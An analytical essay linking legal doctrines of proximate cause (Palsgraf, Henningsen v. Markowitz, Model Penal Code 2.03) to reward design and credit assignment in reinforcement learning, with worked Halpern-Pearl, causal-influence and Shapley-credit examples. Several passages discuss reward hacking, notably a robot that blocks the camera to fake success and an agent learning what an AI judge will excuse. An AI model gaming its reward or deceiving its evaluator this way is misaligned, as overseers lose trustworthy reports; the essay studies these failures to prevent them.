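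Courts may describe the danger fairly broadly. In *Proximate Cause Decoded*, Grady cites a case in which a defendant let explosive gas build up in a ship's hold, and lightning set it off. The defendant was liable no matter how unlikely the lightning was, because the danger of explosive gas is that something will ignite it. Grady contrasts this with an imaginary case in which a careless collision sends a barge to a repair wharf, where lightning strikes it. The collision only put the barge where lightning happened to strike, so its connection to the strike is a coincidence.

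The rule's verdict depends on how broadly we describe the danger. If the danger of giving a child a gun is that "somebody will get hurt", the father is liable after all. Philosophers had the same trouble with plans, where the verdict depended on how much detail they attributed to the agent's plan. The rule works well in the gun case because everybody describes the danger the same way.

### When somebody else steps in

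Often another person acts between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In December 1924, a New York shopkeeper named Markowitz sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy, although state law forbade selling one to anyone under sixteen. The boy's mother asked Markowitz to take it back, but he refused, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it and took it to a cellar, where he and a friend shot at a paper target that covered a hole in the door. A shot went through and blinded a seven-year-old in one eye.

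In *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928) the court held the shopkeeper liable. It borrowed a test from the legal scholar Joseph Beale, under which a defendant's responsibility ends once the "active force" he set in motion has come to rest in a position of apparent safety. The court thought the force of the sale had remained "potentially active" while the rifle was hidden. What it meant by this is unclear. Beale himself had written that a defendant is no longer responsible if explosives pass into an adult's hands and a child then gets hold of them, which would seem to cover the mother and the rifle.

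Other decisions about intervening acts are easier to understand together. A town that left a dangerous hole was liable when somebody carelessly knocked a passer-by into it, but not when somebody pushed the victim in on purpose. A person who injures someone is also liable for additional harm caused by ordinary medical carelessness, but in one case a surgeon mixed up two patients and operated on the wrong side, and the court let the original wrongdoer off.

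Grady uses two shipping cases to argue that probability cannot explain this pattern. In the first, a steamer hit a sailing ship and destroyed its compass and the log that measured distance. The ship's captain lost his bearings and ran aground, and the steamer's owners had to pay for the wreck. In the second, a tug damaged a barge. The man in charge of the barge didn't check whether it was still seaworthy before letting people load coal onto it, and it sank. The tug's owners did not have to pay for the coal. Nobody could say beforehand which sequence was less likely. The difference was the gross neglect of the man on the barge, which became known only after the event. Grady concludes that such facts usually matter more to proximate cause than any estimate made in advance.

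### Intended results that come about oddly

The rules so far mostly concern people who did not want the harm. The closest legal counterpart to the philosophers' deviant causal chains is section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, a criminal code that the American Law Institute drafted for states to adopt. *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause* (Robinson, 2015) explains the section with a standard example. A gunman shoots at a man and misses. The man runs away, and twenty blocks later a piano falls from a hoist and kills him. The gunman wanted the man dead, and the man would be alive if the gunman had not fired, but everyone agrees that this is attempted murder and not murder.

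The section has a but-for test, followed by a provision for crimes that require an intended result. If the actual result is not what the defendant intended or expected, it counts only if the harm is of the same kind and the way it came about was not "too remote or accidental" for the law to hold him liable fairly. The death under the piano is the intended kind of harm, but it is far too accidental. The death under the pigs would presumably fail for the same reason.

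Robinson thinks the verdict is right but the reasoning behind it is badly confused. The Code's drafters treated remoteness as part of the defendant's *culpability*, the state of mind that the crime requires. But the gunman had the state of mind that murder requires. The connection between his shot and the death was too weak.

The mistake affects what juries have to decide. Suppose a killer aims at the heart but hits a lung, and the victim drowns in his own blood. Nobody cares about the difference, but a jury applying the section has to decide whether the death he caused is of the same "kind" as the one he planned.

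Or suppose that the gunman shoots at one man, and a bystander runs off and dies under the piano. A separate part of the section, on "transferred intent", lets an intention to kill one person count as an intention to kill another. Once that rule supplies the missing state of mind, the protection against remote results may no longer apply, which would make the gunman a murderer. Crimes that require no particular state of mind about the result raise a similar problem. For these, the drafters had to add a special clause requiring the result to be a "probable consequence" of the conduct.

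Robinson proposes moving the phrase "too remote or accidental" into the definition of causation. Conduct would cause a result if the result would not have occurred without the conduct and was not too remote or accidental. The defendant's state of mind would be a separate question.

This is much tidier, but I doubt whether remoteness and intention separate so cleanly.

Suppose the gunman knew that the hoist was about to give way and fired to drive the man beneath it. The shot, the man's flight and the falling piano are the same, but the death is now surely murder. Whether a result is accidental seems to depend partly on what the person was trying to do. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-215* defends the Code's approach on related grounds, calling "proximate cause" a poor label for considerations that concern culpability.

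Robinson does admire the phrase itself. Earlier law gave juries either almost no guidance or fixed rules that were complicated but incomplete, and often at odds with the community's sense of justice. A broad standard directs the jury's attention to the relevant factors and lets the jury weigh them. Some states have added a factor. For example, under the New Jersey Code of Criminal Justice's *Causal relationship between conduct and result* (2022), an unplanned result must also not be too "dependent on another's volitional act".

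### What people regard as normal

The philosopher Joshua Knobe and the legal scholar Scott Shapiro argue that what people count as a cause depends on what they regard as normal, and that courts follow the same pattern. This matters if juries are to rely on their own sense of what counts as a cause.

The basic experiment used a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, though both usually do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. The two acts contributed equally, but participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

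Another experiment is evidence against the explanation that people want to blame the professor and adjust their view of the causes to fit. In it, Sue buys the left-hand bookend of a pair, and her husband Bill gets the right-hand one from a friend. Participants thought Sue was less of a cause of the couple's owning the pair when Bill had stolen his bookend than when he had bought it. Owning a pair of bookends is harmless, so there was no bad outcome to blame anyone for.

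Thomas Icard and colleagues proposed a formula for such judgments. People imagine normal possibilities more readily than abnormal ones. When they imagine the act not happening, they check whether it was necessary for the result, and when they imagine it happening, they check whether it was sufficient:

strength = P(no act) × necessity + P(act) × sufficiency

Here P is how readily the possibility comes to mind. Suppose, for illustration, that people give the professor's forbidden act a P of 0.2 and the assistant's permitted act a P of 0.8. Both acts were necessary, so necessity is 1 for each. The professor's act is sufficient only if the assistant also takes a pen, which people imagine 80% of the time, so its strength is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The assistant's act has a strength of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

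The formula also predicts, surprisingly, that an abnormal act should seem *less* of a cause when either of two acts would have been enough, because neither is then necessary. The researchers tested this with a motion detector that goes off if anyone enters a room. Billy and Suzy both came in at nine, and participants thought Billy was less of a cause of the alarm when his boss had told him to stay away.

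Knobe and Shapiro then apply the idea to intervening acts. A later event displaces the defendant's conduct as the cause if it is more abnormal than that conduct, either statistically or morally. Leaving a hole open therefore still counts as the cause if another person carelessly bumps the victim into it, but not if that person pushes the victim deliberately, which is worse than leaving the hole. The man who illegally sold a rifle stayed liable because the mother who hid it poorly had behaved no worse than he had.

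This explains *Henningsen* better than "active force" does, but some cases don't fit. A hotel that leaves its safe unlocked is liable for stolen jewels, although theft is worse than forgetfulness. Knobe and Shapiro suggest an exception for people whose duty was to guard against exactly that wrong, and acknowledge that no experiment yet supports it. When a child darts in front of a speeding car, courts have let the driver off, although the driver behaved worse than the child. Knobe and Shapiro attribute this to policy. These two exceptions make the theory harder to refute. Knobe and Shapiro also took their cases from a single textbook and judged for themselves which act was more abnormal. Their evidence would be more convincing if people who did not know the verdicts had made those judgments.

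The psychologist Mark Alicke and colleagues interpret the experiments differently and still attribute the effect of wrongdoing to a desire to blame. The legal philosopher Michael Moore makes a more basic objection. He argues that wrongness should not affect causation because moral qualities do not cause anything. He thinks courts that treat a worse act as more of a cause are making an understandable mistake.

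### Paying for good results

These rules all allocate blame, but property law also has a rule about pay, which is closer to a training reward. A real estate broker who works on commission usually earns it only by being the *procuring cause* of the sale. In *Greene v. Hellman* (1980), New York's highest court held that the broker need not have dominated the negotiations, but that there must be a direct and proximate link between the broker's introduction and the sale.

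If the owner sells to her cousin without the broker's help, the broker earns no commission, even though the owner has the sale she wanted. Likewise, the idle robot gets no reward when its block slides into place. A but-for test would be enough to rule out both, since each outcome would have happened anyway. The requirement of a direct link matters when the broker did make some difference, for instance by showing the house to a couple who lost interest but mentioned it a year later to the eventual buyer.

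Section 29 was written about harm, but it suggests a more definite rule for rewards: a designer should reward an act only for results that come from what made the act worth encouraging. To apply this rule, she would first list the ways the act was likely to lead to success, much as a court lists the dangers of a careless act. She would then give the reward only if the success came about in one of those ways.

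Moving the arm towards the block was worth encouraging because the arm might push the block onto the square. In the fluke, the box pushed it instead, so the robot gets no reward, for the same reason that the father does not pay for the injured foot. The *Wagon Mound* test would be less useful here, because a block on the square is the kind of result one would foresee when a robot reaches for a block, and under that test the odd way it got there would hardly matter.

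The rule is less certain if the box falls the same way every time, because hitting the shelf is then a reliable way to move the block. Someone has to decide whether that reliability makes it worth encouraging. The designer might find the method ingenious, or she might object to what it does to the shelf.

An agent that blocks the camera earns nothing either, because blocking it was not worth encouraging. But this holds only if the designer judges what is worth encouraging independently of the camera's report. If an act is worth encouraging whenever it raises the expected reward, then blocking the camera qualifies, and the agent earns the reward because it results from the very thing that made the act qualify. Negligence law avoids this circularity because its standard of reasonable care does not come from the damages, and a reward needs a similarly independent standard.

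It also needs somebody to apply the standard. Courts decide one case at a time, after the event, knowing what happened, so they can use a phrase like "too remote or accidental". They could also settle a case on the neglect of the man on the barge when no estimate of probability would have settled it. A reward function has to score every attempt, often by a rule somebody wrote before seeing any of them. Robinson's complaint about fixed rules in criminal law applies to such a rule too.

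A person or an AI system could instead judge each attempt, much as a court judges each case. The second AI system in ExploitGym was supposed to do this. But training repeats the judgment thousands of times and strengthens whatever passes, including behaviour that merely looks acceptable to the judge. The system being trained can therefore learn by trial and error what the judge will excuse, which the guards who helped a man onto a train in *Palsgraf* had not done with a court.

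## Testing whether the agent caused the result at all

Courts apply the but-for test before they consider proximate cause, and designers of a training reward could likewise first check whether the result would have happened without the agent's actions. This check seems an easy way to avoid rewarding an agent that did nothing and got lucky, but it also withholds the reward from some agents that plainly earned it, because something else would have produced the result if they hadn't.

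### A backup cause

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test. A robot's push would fail the test in the same way if it moved the robot's block onto the square shortly before the block would have slid there anyway.

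Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that was meant to get such cases right. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, presents the third version. In the simplest model of the story, ST is 1 if Suzy throws, BT is 1 if Billy throws, and the bottle shatters (BS = 1) if either does, so BS = max(ST, BT). This has the same form as the earlier equation for the push and the tilted floor. Suzy and Billy are interchangeable in it, so no definition could use it to single out Suzy. Halpern therefore adds variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle, SH for Suzy's and BH for Billy's:

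SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, otherwise 0

BS = max(SH, BH)

An event X = x is then an *actual cause* of a result if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the result both happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the result would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

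When W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The third condition excludes irrelevant events from a cause, so if a dropped cigarette causes a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" does not count as a cause.

Suzy and Billy both threw (ST = BT = 1). Her rock hit (SH = 1), his did not (BH = 0), and the bottle shattered (BS = 1). To test Suzy's throw, we put BH in the set W, which holds it at 0, and change ST to 0. Then SH = 0 and BS = max(0, 0) = 0, so the bottle does not shatter and her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we change BT to 0. Suzy's rock still hits, and the bottle shatters whichever variables we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

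Earlier versions also let the variables in W take values they never actually had, which admitted too many causes. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots and kills a prisoner with his own gun. The 2001 version counted A's loading as a cause of the death, because it allowed the assumption that B had shot and C had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005, and in 2015 Halpern allowed only actual values in W.

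The verdict still depends on which variables the model contains. In the model without SH and BH, the two throws together are a cause, but neither is a cause by itself. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage, because adding variables for the mechanism is a way of showing that the mechanism matters. A designer must therefore decide which intermediate steps to include before she can compute a verdict. Halpern also admits that he knows of no convincing argument that any particular definition of causation is the right one.

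### Normal and abnormal alternatives

Holding variables fixed can create strange scenarios. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The man survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, he dies. The definition therefore makes the antidote a cause of his survival, even though the assassin wouldn't have added the poison without it.

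In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) handle such cases by ranking scenarios according to how *normal* they are. Something counts as a cause only if the scenario used to show this is at least as normal as what actually happened. A scenario in which the assassin adds poison without his only reason for doing so arguably fails this requirement, so the antidote is not a cause. "Normal" can refer to what is frequent, what a rule requires or how a machine is supposed to work. The definition therefore includes the influence of normality that Knobe and Shapiro found in judgments about causation.

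The idle robot shows why a reward needs a ranking of scenarios by how normal they are. If the robot had held the block back as it slid, the block would not have reached the square, so doing nothing passes the but-for test. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a neighbour does not water someone's flowers and they die. Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour caused this, and different rankings reproduce their different answers. For the robot, the designer could stipulate that doing nothing is the default. A scenario where the robot keeps the block off the square is then less normal than what happened, so idling no longer counts as a cause.

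Halpern and Hitchcock anticipate the objection that causation should not depend on anyone's norms. They reply that the model's equations are objective and that norms matter only afterwards, when we single out causes. I find this convincing, but the designer still has to write a ranking.

Testing whether the agent caused the result is hard in a realistic environment. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine pushing a block along a line with an obstacle some distance behind it. The obstacle's position is an actual cause of the successful push, because the push would have failed with the obstacle directly in front of the block. The same would be true of an obstacle three million metres away, and of every object in a crowded room. A ranking could exclude these causes, but writing one by hand for a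 large, continuous environment is impractical. Chuck and colleagues instead learn from data in which states the block's movement does not depend on the obstacle, and ignore the obstacle in those states.

Testing for causation can also take a lot of computation. Halpern proves that checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With 30 other variables, there are about a billion possible sets W. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) reports some progress with a probabilistic definition. Its two algorithms found the causes of safety violations in simulations of an underpowered car, a lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot. They had not yet been extended to models in which an agent chooses its actions.

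### Adding what the agent believed

Even with a perfect definition of causation, a reward based on causation alone would credit agents for effects they could not have known about. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines responsibility using both a causal condition and a condition on the agent's beliefs.

Beckers's causal condition differs from Halpern's because of a variant of the loaded-gun example in which C fires only if B does not. Under Halpern's definition, A's loading of the gun becomes part of a cause of the death, because if A had left it unloaded and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Beckers thinks this is a mistake, since nobody fired the gun that A loaded. He starts instead from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together guarantee the result. He follows such links step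 by step from the action to the result, and requires that there be at least one alternative action that would not have caused the result along the same path or part of it.

The belief condition holds if the agent thought that another action was available that would have either

- made the result less likely, or
- left the result equally likely but made it less likely that the agent would be its cause.

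The second option covers a member of a firing squad who is sure that the others will shoot. He can avoid being one of the killers even though he can't change the victim's chance of survival.

Beckers puts the likelihood of the result first because of a case with a bomb. A man believes there is a 60% chance that his partner will set it off. Flipping his own switch makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, he has a 40% chance of causing the explosion if he flips the switch and a 60% chance if he doesn't. Flipping it minimises his chance of being the cause, but he is clearly responsible if his switch sets off the bomb.

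Beckers treats responsibility as a precondition for praise as well as blame, so a reward could depend on it. An agent that flips a light switch and unforeseeably causes a short circuit is not responsible, and a robot that moved a block just as unforeseeably would get no reward. But the robot that succeeded by fluke was reaching for the block and presumably believed that reaching made success more likely. It therefore meets the belief condition, which compares probabilities of the result and ignores how the result came about. The condition is also weaker than intention, since a robot can meet it without aiming at the result.

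Requiring the robot to have control might exclude the fluke in which its arm slips, but it would not exclude the version in which the arm moves exactly as commanded and hits a shelf the robot had not noticed. Beckers sets control aside by assuming that an AI system has it whenever its program runs correctly. The belief condition also requires a record of the agent's probability estimates, which many trained policies do not produce.

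### Measuring influence during training

Researchers who train robots mostly use simpler measures. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, propose *causal action influence*. It is the mutual information between the agent's action A and an object's next state S′, given the current state s:

C(s) = I(S′; A | S = s) = Eₐ[ D( P(S′ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ | s) ) ]

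Here Eₐ is the average over possible actions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula compares what the object will probably do after a particular action with what it will probably do when the action is unknown. If the action makes no difference, C is 0.

Suppose a robot's gripper is next to a block and the robot chooses between pushing and idling with equal probability. The block moves with probability 0.9 after a push and 0.1 otherwise, so the overall probability is 0.5. The divergence for a push is

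0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

The divergence for idling is the same by symmetry, so C is about 0.53 bits. If the gripper is a metre away, the block moves with probability 0.1 whatever the robot does, and C is 0.

The result is a property of the situation, so it is 0.53 bits whether the robot then pushes or idles. Seitzer and colleagues accept this because the but-for test counts too many actions as causes. If a robot arm near an object moves away, the object stays still. Had the arm touched the object, the object would have moved, so moving away counts as a cause of where the object is. Every possible action passes the test in this way, so they measure only whether the agent *could* affect the object. An idle robot whose gripper happens to be next to a sliding block therefore gets a high score.

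To compute C, they train a neural network to predict the object's next position, then compare its predictions for 64 randomly chosen actions. They tested C on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object. About 97% of the time, C was higher at a moment when the arm could affect the object than at a moment when it couldn't, compared with 79% for the simulator's record of physical contact. They used a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step to decide when it could affect the object, so both figures depend on how accurate that rule is.

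Seitzer and colleagues then added the measure to the task reward:

reward = task reward + λ × C(s)

With λ set well, the robot reached a 60% success rate about four times faster than without the bonus. With the bonus but no task reward, it learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air after 2,000 attempts. This is useful preparation for many tasks, but it was not behavior that anyone had specified. When λ was too large, the bonus outweighed the task reward.

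### Discarding successes the robot had no part in

*Hindsight relabelling*, a common training trick, produces a lot of idle luck. A robot that has to move a block to a chosen place almost always fails at first, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Hindsight relabelling turns these failures into successes by treating the place where the block ended up as the goal. If the robot was supposed to push the block to the left corner but pushed it to the right corner, it at least learns how to reach the right corner.

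But in most early attempts the robot never touches the block. Relabelling then makes the block's starting position the goal, so the robot gets full reward for leaving the block alone. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that leaving the block alone is right only when it starts at its goal, which almost never happens in the real task. In simulated air hockey, relabelling can reward a robot for missing the puck and letting it fall to the bottom of the table.

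Their remedy is to keep a relabelled attempt only if the robot affected the block. They say that object i interacts with object j at a given step if removing i would change the probability of what j actually did:

p(s′ⱼ | s) ≠ p(s′ⱼ | s without object i)

Here s is the full current state and s′ⱼ is the state that object j reached next. Since nobody can observe the scene without the object, a neural network predicts both probabilities. The test reports an interaction if

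log p(s′ⱼ | s) − log p(s′ⱼ | s without object i) > ε

where ε is a threshold, set to 1 in the main experiments. For example, if the block's movement has a predicted probability of 0.6 with the gripper there and 0.02 without it, the difference in natural logarithms is 3.4, so the gripper and the block are interacting.

Ideally the network learns from some attempts in which objects really are missing, but for the robot tasks Chuck and colleagues used a substitute. If they could predict an object's movement at a given step well from its own state alone, they assumed nothing else was affecting it. They then trained the network on those steps with other objects randomly hidden. Running the full test on every pair of objects is slow, so they also trained a second network to reproduce its results. They alternated between training the two networks, each on the other's latest output.

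The detector then fits into training as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the attempt goes into the ordinary training data.
2. The detector finds the interactions at each step. Together they form a graph whose links run forwards in time.
3. If no path leads from the robot's actions to the block, the attempt gets no relabelled copy.
4. If there is a path, the procedure picks a moment at which the robot's influence has reached the block, and relabels the block's position at that moment as the goal.
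5. The robot's policy learns from the ordinary and the relabelled data, and the loop starts again.

Chuck and colleagues measured how often the detector was wrong on test data in which half the examples were interactions:

| Setting | Error of the null test | Error of the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Colliding shapes, two-object version | 4.5% | 13.7% |
| Colliding shapes, six-object version | 7.4% | 16.0% |
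| Air hockey | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Artificial system of six variables | 25.1% | 27.3% |

The improvement is large for the colliding shapes and the kitchen but small for block pushing, where the best earlier method came from the 2024 paper on distant obstacles.

With the filter, the robots reached the same performance with as little as a quarter of the experience. The learned detector worked about as well as the simulator's own record of contacts, and sometimes better, possibly because it ignored contacts that barely moved the object. But it was slower than ordinary relabelling, taking 21 hours instead of 15 for ten million steps of block pushing, and 62 hours instead of 23 for the colliding shapes.

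The filter applies only to the relabelled copies, so the idle robot still gets its ordinary reward if the floor tilts and the block slides onto the real target. To remove that reward too, a designer would have to apply the same test to the task reward, which is not the use Chuck and colleagues tested.

### Where the measures break

The null test can still detect a cause when a backup cause exists, because it covers one step at a time. If a robot pushes a block that would have slid to the same place later, removing the gripper changes where the block is at the next step, so the test detects the push. The test fails when two causes act at once and either would be enough alone. If two grippers hold a block still on a slope and each could hold it alone, removing one changes nothing, so the test finds that neither is interacting with the block. Halpern's definition would at least identify the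 two together as the cause.

Errors in the learned model are more serious than the table suggests, because interactions made up half of the test data but occur in 0.5% of steps or fewer in many of these environments. If the detector is wrong 5% of the time, both on steps with interactions and on steps without them, then in 10,000 steps with 50 real interactions it will find about 48 of the real ones and report roughly 500 false ones. Chuck and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only attempts that have a minimum number of interactions. In settings with obstacles, they also use a simpler filter that requires the part the robot controls to affect the block directly. If a detector were used as a reward, training would also strengthen any behaviour that triggers a false alarm.

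The test also requires a definition of "absent". It is easy to imagine the scene without a gripper, but removing the table would make the block fall, so by this test the table is always interacting with the block. Choosing the alternative to an action is harder still. The alternative to pushing could be doing nothing, acting at random or holding the block back, and using the last of these made idling count as a cause of success. Seitzer and colleagues compare actions chosen at random, partly because some agents have no action that leaves the world unaffected.

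The last problem is that an agent rewarded for having more influence will meddle, seeking influence whether or not it helps, like the robot that held an object in the air. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase a user's *empowerment*, measured as the mutual information between the user's actions and later states of the world. The assistants could move boxes around a grid that the user shared with a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's exact objective, even on the same grids. These assistants were increasing somebody else's influence rather than their own, so the results are only indirect evidence about a robot rewarded for moving things. But they show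 that maximising a measure of influence can cause harm that the measure doesn't capture.

A designer can avoid much of this by making influence a condition for the reward instead of a source of it. The robot would get its usual reward of 1 if it affected the block at all, and more influence would earn nothing extra. It might still learn to tap a block that is already sliding towards the square.

### What happens to the five runs

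With a sensible default, all the causal tests except causal action influence exclude cases where the robot does nothing and the result happens by luck. In these cases, no path leads from the robot's actions to the block, and doing nothing made no difference. Causal action influence excludes them only if the block was out of the robot's reach.

The fluke passes the test because an unbroken causal path leads from the robot's arm through the shelf and the box to the block. The simpler filter that requires direct influence would reject this run, but it would also reject one in which the robot sensibly pushed the block with a stick. And it would accept a run in which the arm itself slipped and knocked the block onto the square.

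In the blocked-camera case, whether the robot passes the test depends on which variable the designer treats as the result. It passes if the result is the camera's report, which it caused, and fails if the result is the block's true position, because the block never arrived. But a designer who could reliably measure the true position could reward that directly, without a causal test.

The run with cancelling errors passes every test here, because the robot really did push the block onto the square.

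### Moving the target

These tests detect whether the robot's action affected the result, but not whether the result depended on what the robot was trying to do. Peacocke and Bishop's sensitivity condition concerns this dependence, which one could measure in a simulator. The following procedure and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Take a successful attempt and restore its starting state, along with every random factor, including any tilt of the floor or slip of the arm. Move the target somewhere else, tell the robot where it is, and run the attempt again. Do this for 100 different targets, and count how often the block ends up within 5 centimetres of the new one. The counts might look like this:

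| Run | Hits in 100, by a sensor the robot cannot affect | Hits in 100, by the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended push | 97 | 97 |
| 2. Idle luck | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Fluke | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Blocked camera | 0 | 100 |
| 5. Cancelling errors | 50 | 50 |

In the idle luck and fluke cases, the block goes to the same place as before, so it hits only the few new targets nearby. The robot with the cancelling errors succeeds at distances between 25 and 75 centimetres, which covers half the targets if they are spread evenly between 0 and 100 centimetres. The robot that blocks the camera gets a perfect score from it, because the camera falsely reports success wherever the target is.

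The test has to restore the random factors because, without the slip, a competent robot would hit 97 of the new targets even if its original success was a fluke. The count would then measure only general skill, as an archer's record does. A simulator can replay a slip exactly, but a physical laboratory usually can't.

A designer could tell 97% from 3% with five reruns instead of 100. A majority vote would give the wrong verdict on either kind of run less than once in 3,000 times. Detecting the cancelling errors would take more reruns and a well-chosen range of targets. A robot that learned to aim the falling box so that it landed the block on any given target would score as well as the robot that pushes.

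## Crediting each action against what would have happened otherwise

Pushing a block can involve hundreds of small motor commands, but the reward is a single number at the end. Working out which commands deserve credit for it is the *credit assignment problem*, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. The causal tests for influence mostly check whether the robot affected the block at all. A finer approach compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the robot had acted differently at that moment, and credits the action with the difference.

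These methods have become good at separating skill from luck. But even when they assign credit accurately, they do not stop an agent from cheating in a way that works reliably.

### Baselines and advantages

REINFORCE gives every action in a successful attempt the same weight, R − b. Two changes make this fairer. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so its weight should depend only on the return from that moment on, written Gₜ. And instead of the average return over all attempts, b can be the average return from the state the agent is in. This average is the state's *value*, V(s), and the update becomes the sum over all steps of

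(Gₜ − V(sₜ)) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Anything subtracted in this way is a *baseline*. A baseline b that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the available actions always sum to 1:

E[ b × ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b × Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b × ∇1 = 0

A good baseline therefore makes the updates less erratic without changing where they lead on average.

The *advantage* of an action is the average return after taking it, minus the value of the state. Suppose a robot pushes half the time and idles half the time. If pushing succeeds in 80% of attempts and idling in 10%, the value of the starting state is 0.45. Pushing has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, and idling has one of −0.35.

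### Separating skill from luck

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, judges an action by what happened later. It divides the probability that the agent took the action, given a later state, by the policy's usual probability of taking it. The robot's policy pushes 50% of the time, but if the block is on the square, the chance that the robot pushed is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. The ratio is therefore about 1.8 for pushing and 0.2 for idling.

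*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) puts hindsight into the baseline instead. In its example, Alice is learning soccer and joins a game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, an ordinary baseline would be about 0, because nobody knew beforehand how good Megan was, and each of Alice's mistakes would get a weight of 1. If teams with a player like Megan win 95% of their games, a baseline that accounts for her skill is 0.9, and the weight falls to 0.1.

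This is legitimate only because Alice did not affect how good Megan is. If the baseline included the half-time score, it would subtract the credit for any good pass that had produced the lead. Mesnard and colleagues prove that a hindsight baseline leaves the average update unchanged if the hindsight information is independent of the action, given the state. Under the same condition, the weights vary no more than they would with an ordinary baseline. The agent isn't told how good Megan is, so the researchers train a network to extract useful information from the rest of the attempt, with a constraint that keeps out information about the action.

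In 2023, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues measured how much an action raises the probability of a later reward. In the example above, a push raises the probability of success from 0.45 to 0.8, an increase of 78%.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split the return itself. They treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second agent called "nature", and give nature's moves advantages of their own. Without discounting, the split is

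return = value of the starting state + advantages of the agent's actions + advantages of nature's moves

The second term is skill and the third is luck. A successful push gives 1 = 0.45 + 0.35 + 0.20. When the robot idles and the block slides onto the square anyway, the split is 1 = 0.45 − 0.35 + 0.90, which correctly attributes the success to luck. But idling gets −0.35 whether the floor was tilted that day or level, because an advantage is an average over everything that might have followed. In the terms of the small causal model of the push, the advantage describes an intervention and not a counterfactual.

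### Replaying an attempt with other actions

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. They record an attempt, pick a set Z of its actions, and use a simulator to find out what would have happened with those actions replaced:

1. The replay starts from the recorded starting state.
2. At each step in Z, it takes a new action from a *baseline policy*, which represents what the agent would otherwise have done.
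3. At every other step, it reuses the recorded action if the replay is still in the recorded state. If not, it takes a new action from the agent's own policy.
4. If the state and action both match the record, it reuses the recorded next state and reward. If not, the simulator draws new ones.

Subtracting the return of the replay from the actual return gives f(Z), the contribution of the replaced actions.

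Replacing one action at a time would not be enough. If an attempt needed two actions to succeed, replacing either would lose the whole reward, and each action would get full credit for the same success. Li and colleagues therefore use *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing winnings among cooperating players. Imagine replacing the actions one after another in a random order. An action's credit is the difference its own replacement makes, averaged over all possible orders:

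φₜ = Σ [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ]

The sum runs over every set Z of actions other than t, and T is the number of actions in the attempt. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the actions in Z come before action t. The credits add up to the actual return minus the return with every action replaced. An attempt with 100 actions has far too many sets to try them all, so Li and colleagues sample a few at random and use each replay to update the credit of every action.

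They want credit to meet four requirements:

- *Admissibility*: an action that did not cause the outcome gets no credit.
- *Power*: an action that did cause it gets some.
- *Normality*: if two actions have equal effects, the one with the more probable alternatives gets more credit, so an action the agent would have taken anyway gets less.
- *Effect scaling*: against the same baseline policy, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

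Li and colleagues offer a proof that Shapley credit meets all four, but the part about power has a gap. It shows only that one term of the sum is not zero, and the other terms could cancel it. Suppose an agent earns 1 if two switches match. It always turns both on, and the baseline policy always turns both off. Changing either switch alone would lose the reward, so both actions caused it, but changing both would keep it. Each action's credit is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

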